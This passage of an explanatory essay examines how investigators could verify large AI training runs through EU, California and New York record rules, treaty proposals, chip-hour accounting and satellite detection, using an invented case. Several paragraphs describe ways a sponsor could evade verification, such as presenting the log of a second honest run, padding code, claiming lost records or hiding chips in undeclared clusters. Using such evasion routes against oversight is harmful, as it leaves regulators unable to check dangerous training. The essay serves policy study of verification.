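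If the state had no part in the run and bought the finished model from Cedar a month later, it might end up with the same weights. The transcript, the chip signatures and Birch's customer file would be the same too. But the state would have given no instructions for the training, so under Article 8 the run would be Cedar's conduct alone.

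## Who would have to keep records, and what a missing record shows

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws on advanced AI models in California and New York require developers to keep a training transcript. If investigators asked Birch for one today, Birch could say it had deleted the checkpoints, and the deletion would have broken none of these laws. Some developers must describe their training, but mostly in documents that nobody outside the company checks.

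### What developers must document today

Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model has systemic risk, the company must also, for example, notify the Commission and report incidents. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

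The technical documentation covers the training process, the data sources, the training time and the amount of computation. It normally stays with the developer. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* for it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities see the entries meant for them only on request, and they must state the legal basis and purpose of each request.

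Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* reproduces an entry for evidence of the model's provenance. A hash of the released file would be enough, and it would identify the finished model without committing the developer in advance to particular data or training steps. The form has no entry for checkpoints, chip signatures or anything else that would let an authority replay the run.

The public gets even less information. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission asks for a narrative account that lists the main datasets. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without any meaningful summary.

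The AI Act comes closer than a transcript to identifying the sponsor. It places these duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If Cedar sold the model under its own name, Cedar would be the provider, even though Birch ran the training. But if the state kept the model for secret use, nobody would be putting it on the market, and the duties would probably not apply.

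California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. If they redact these documents, they must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, requires similar publications. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for others to repeat them, but it had no such rule for training.

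Ansari points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on developers' own figures for computation and have no independent technical way to check them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest comparing two estimates, one based on the chips and the hours they ran, the other on the size of the model and its data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison would expose only large falsifications.

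Erben and colleagues also propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main run, shortly before it starts. If the notice had to include a hash of the settings and data, which no current law requires, it would become an advance commitment of the kind Shavit wants.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside auditors. Someone inside a company could compare its training logs with its bills and ask the staff about any differences, which an official reading a form can't do. But these promises are not legally enforceable. They also bind only the companies that made them, so an evaluator at OpenAI would have no reason to come across Birch.

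### Proposals for checks between states

Proposals for international agreements go much further, but they differ on the value of training records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Five include proof of training, re-running declared work, or both. The two not already discussed are Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and a draft treaty by Scher and a larger group of colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

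| Proposal | Proof of training | Re-running declared work | Upper limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | no | yes | 10^24 operations |
| Aguirre | yes | no | 10^27 operations |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | no | none given |
| Baker and colleagues | yes | yes | none given |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | none given |

The table's two middle columns overlap more than they appear to, because proof-of-learning itself consists of re-running parts of a log. The other three proposals, by groups led by Al Ramiah, Miotti and Wasil, include neither check. They rely on measures such as inspections, and two also rely on identity checks for customers who rent chips.

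Records have a secondary role in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would require all AI chips to be moved into buildings monitored by inspectors and cameras, and inspectors would switch off any hardware whose use they couldn't verify. This avoids having to interpret a doubtful transcript, but it requires far more access than most states have ever granted.

Baker and colleagues give training records a larger role by having organisations that own or use large clusters declare their weights, data, code and some intermediate results. To protect secrets, the organisations would put these files in a trusted cluster or a protected area of a chip instead of giving them to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart want data centres to keep a register of what their chips do. Parts of that work would be re-run in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

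Under an international agreement, the prover could be a government that requires companies on its territory to cooperate. The sponsor's identity would then matter less, because if a country has promised that no forbidden run will take place there, such a run breaks the promise whoever paid for it. In the invented case, however, the country that hosts Alder's data centre would have to answer for the run, and the state that ordered it might not have signed the agreement.

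### Chip time that the transcripts don't explain

A valid transcript is evidence about one run. It can't show that the same chips were used for nothing else that month, or that the owner has no other chips. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checks on declared work and checks for undeclared work, whether in known or hidden data centres. A well-informed cheat will choose the route that is checked least well, so if a verifier catches 99% of false transcripts but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat's risk of being caught is about 30%.

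For known data centres, they propose to account for all the chips' time. The verifier first counts how many hours the chips were active, for example with electricity meters. It then works out how many of those hours the declared runs would have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed used for operations the training requires. Suppose Alder runs 100,000 H100s all year, for a total of 876 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, each chip does 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per hour. If the declared transcripts add up to 1.16 × 10^27 operations, they account for 806 million chip-hours, or 92% of the total.

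The other 8% is 70 million chip-hours, equal to 8,000 chips running all year or the whole cluster running for 29 days. At the same utilisation, that is enough for 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and about one and a half times the estimate for GPT-5. Birch's run took 8.64 million chip-hours, so eight runs of that size would fit in the gap.

The same percentage matters much less in a small cluster, as the table shows for a year at 40% utilisation.

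| H100s in the cluster | Training possible in the unexplained 8% | Share of time that must be explained to rule out a run of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^24 operations | 21% |
| 10,000 | 10^25 operations | 92% |
| 100,000 | 10^26 operations | 99.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^27 operations | 99.92% |

Probably no one could measure chip time to within 1%, because the result depends on an estimate of utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If Alder's customers achieved 45% while the verifier assumed 40%, the declared runs would have taken 82% of the time, leaving 18%, which would be enough for 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

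The opposite error makes an honest operator look guilty. If the operator declares every run but its chips achieve 36.8% utilisation instead of the assumed 40%, the formula accounts for only 92% of the time, and the verifier sees an 8% gap. Assuming a higher utilisation leaves less room for cheating but produces more false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

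They describe two other methods. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, although the energy needed per operation varies with the type of work. Or it could compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared run. An unexpected pattern might then reveal an operator whose software was unusually efficient. Disguised work could defeat this comparison, so the methods are probably most useful together.

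A prover could also try to fill the gap by reporting work that never took place. It could report the same job twice, submit code padded with pointless calculations that it had skipped in the real run, or claim that a model had generated text that was easy to predict without running the model. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and ask the prover to reproduce intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of the three to detect.

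Even with these weaknesses, accounting for chip time makes it harder for a rich sponsor to get away with presenting the log of a second, honest run. Both runs use chip time, and the log covers only one of them. To hide the other, the sponsor would have to run it on chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though they don't claim that such a cluster exists.

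Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer's classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do GPT-5's estimated training computation in a little over six months, and no declared cluster's accounts would include any of it.

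### What a refusal or a gap proves

Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a country is hiding a violation if it won't cooperate. The presumption is reasonable if honest parties can nearly always produce their records, but at present they often can't.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators ask 1,000 operators for their transcripts, and that the 50 who have hidden a run all refuse or say the records are lost. If 10% of the 950 honest operators can't produce their records either, 145 operators have failed to produce records, and only 34% of them are guilty. If just 1% of honest operators fail, the figure rises to 84%. A legal duty to keep transcripts, with enforced rules for backups, would therefore make a missing transcript much stronger evidence than it is now.

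This assumes that guilty operators can only refuse to produce records. If 40 of the 50 instead present the log of a second, honest run, only ten are left without records. If 10% of honest operators also fail to produce records, over 90% of the operators without records are innocent. Missing records therefore help identify careless or poor cheats more than well-funded ones.

Innocent operators can lack records for several reasons, and a verifier can test some of these explanations.

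**Lost or deleted files.** A log of a very large run can take up petabytes, so developers have good reason to delete old checkpoints. But the hashes are tiny, and a verifier can keep its own copy. If the prover has lost a checkpoint but still has the previous one and the data, it can repeat the training in between. If the replay is exact, the result should match the missing checkpoint's hash. Otherwise, the verifier can only check whether the repeated training leads close to the next surviving checkpoint. If the prover has lost the hashes, the data and every checkpoint from the same month, its explanation is much less believable.

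For now, a refusal to allow inspection may only mean that the operator distrusts the inspectors. A company may fear that they will copy its weights, and a government may refuse to open a military data centre that has never trained a large model. O'Gara and colleagues hope that future chips will report how much computation and which data a run used without exposing trade secrets. A refusal would be harder to excuse if such reports or trusted clusters were available and both sides accepted them.

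Older chips without logging firmware can't produce snapshots, even if their owner is honest. The verifier can still ask for bills, power readings and ordinary training logs, and it would be more suspicious if those were missing than if snapshots were.

An operator in a country outside the agreement has no duty to answer requests for records and may refuse them all as a matter of policy. Its refusal is hardly evidence at all, although a customer's decision to move a large training run to such a country might be.

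A verifier can respond in stages before accepting an operator's excuse for a missing record or declaring a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster and partial penalties. The rules could also make refusing to produce a record an offence, so that nobody would have to prove what the missing record contained. The penalty would have to be about as severe as the one for a forbidden run, since otherwise a guilty operator would refuse and accept the lighter penalty.

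An unexplained gap also directs suspicion at the wrong party. If 1% of Alder's chip time is missing from the accounts, Alder has to explain it. If the inquiry leads through Dogwood to Birch, and Birch can't produce a transcript, Birch gets the blame. The gap doesn't suggest that Cedar or a state was involved.

Employees may know things that the records omit. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues propose interviewing them and comparing their answers with the declarations. To protect whistleblowers, the company would have to send many employees on short visits to an office that the verifier controls, so that the company couldn't tell which of them had reported something. Baker and colleagues admit that a small, loyal team could still keep a secret. In the invented case, any of Cedar's engineers could tell an inspector who employed them, if the inspector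 knew whom to ask.
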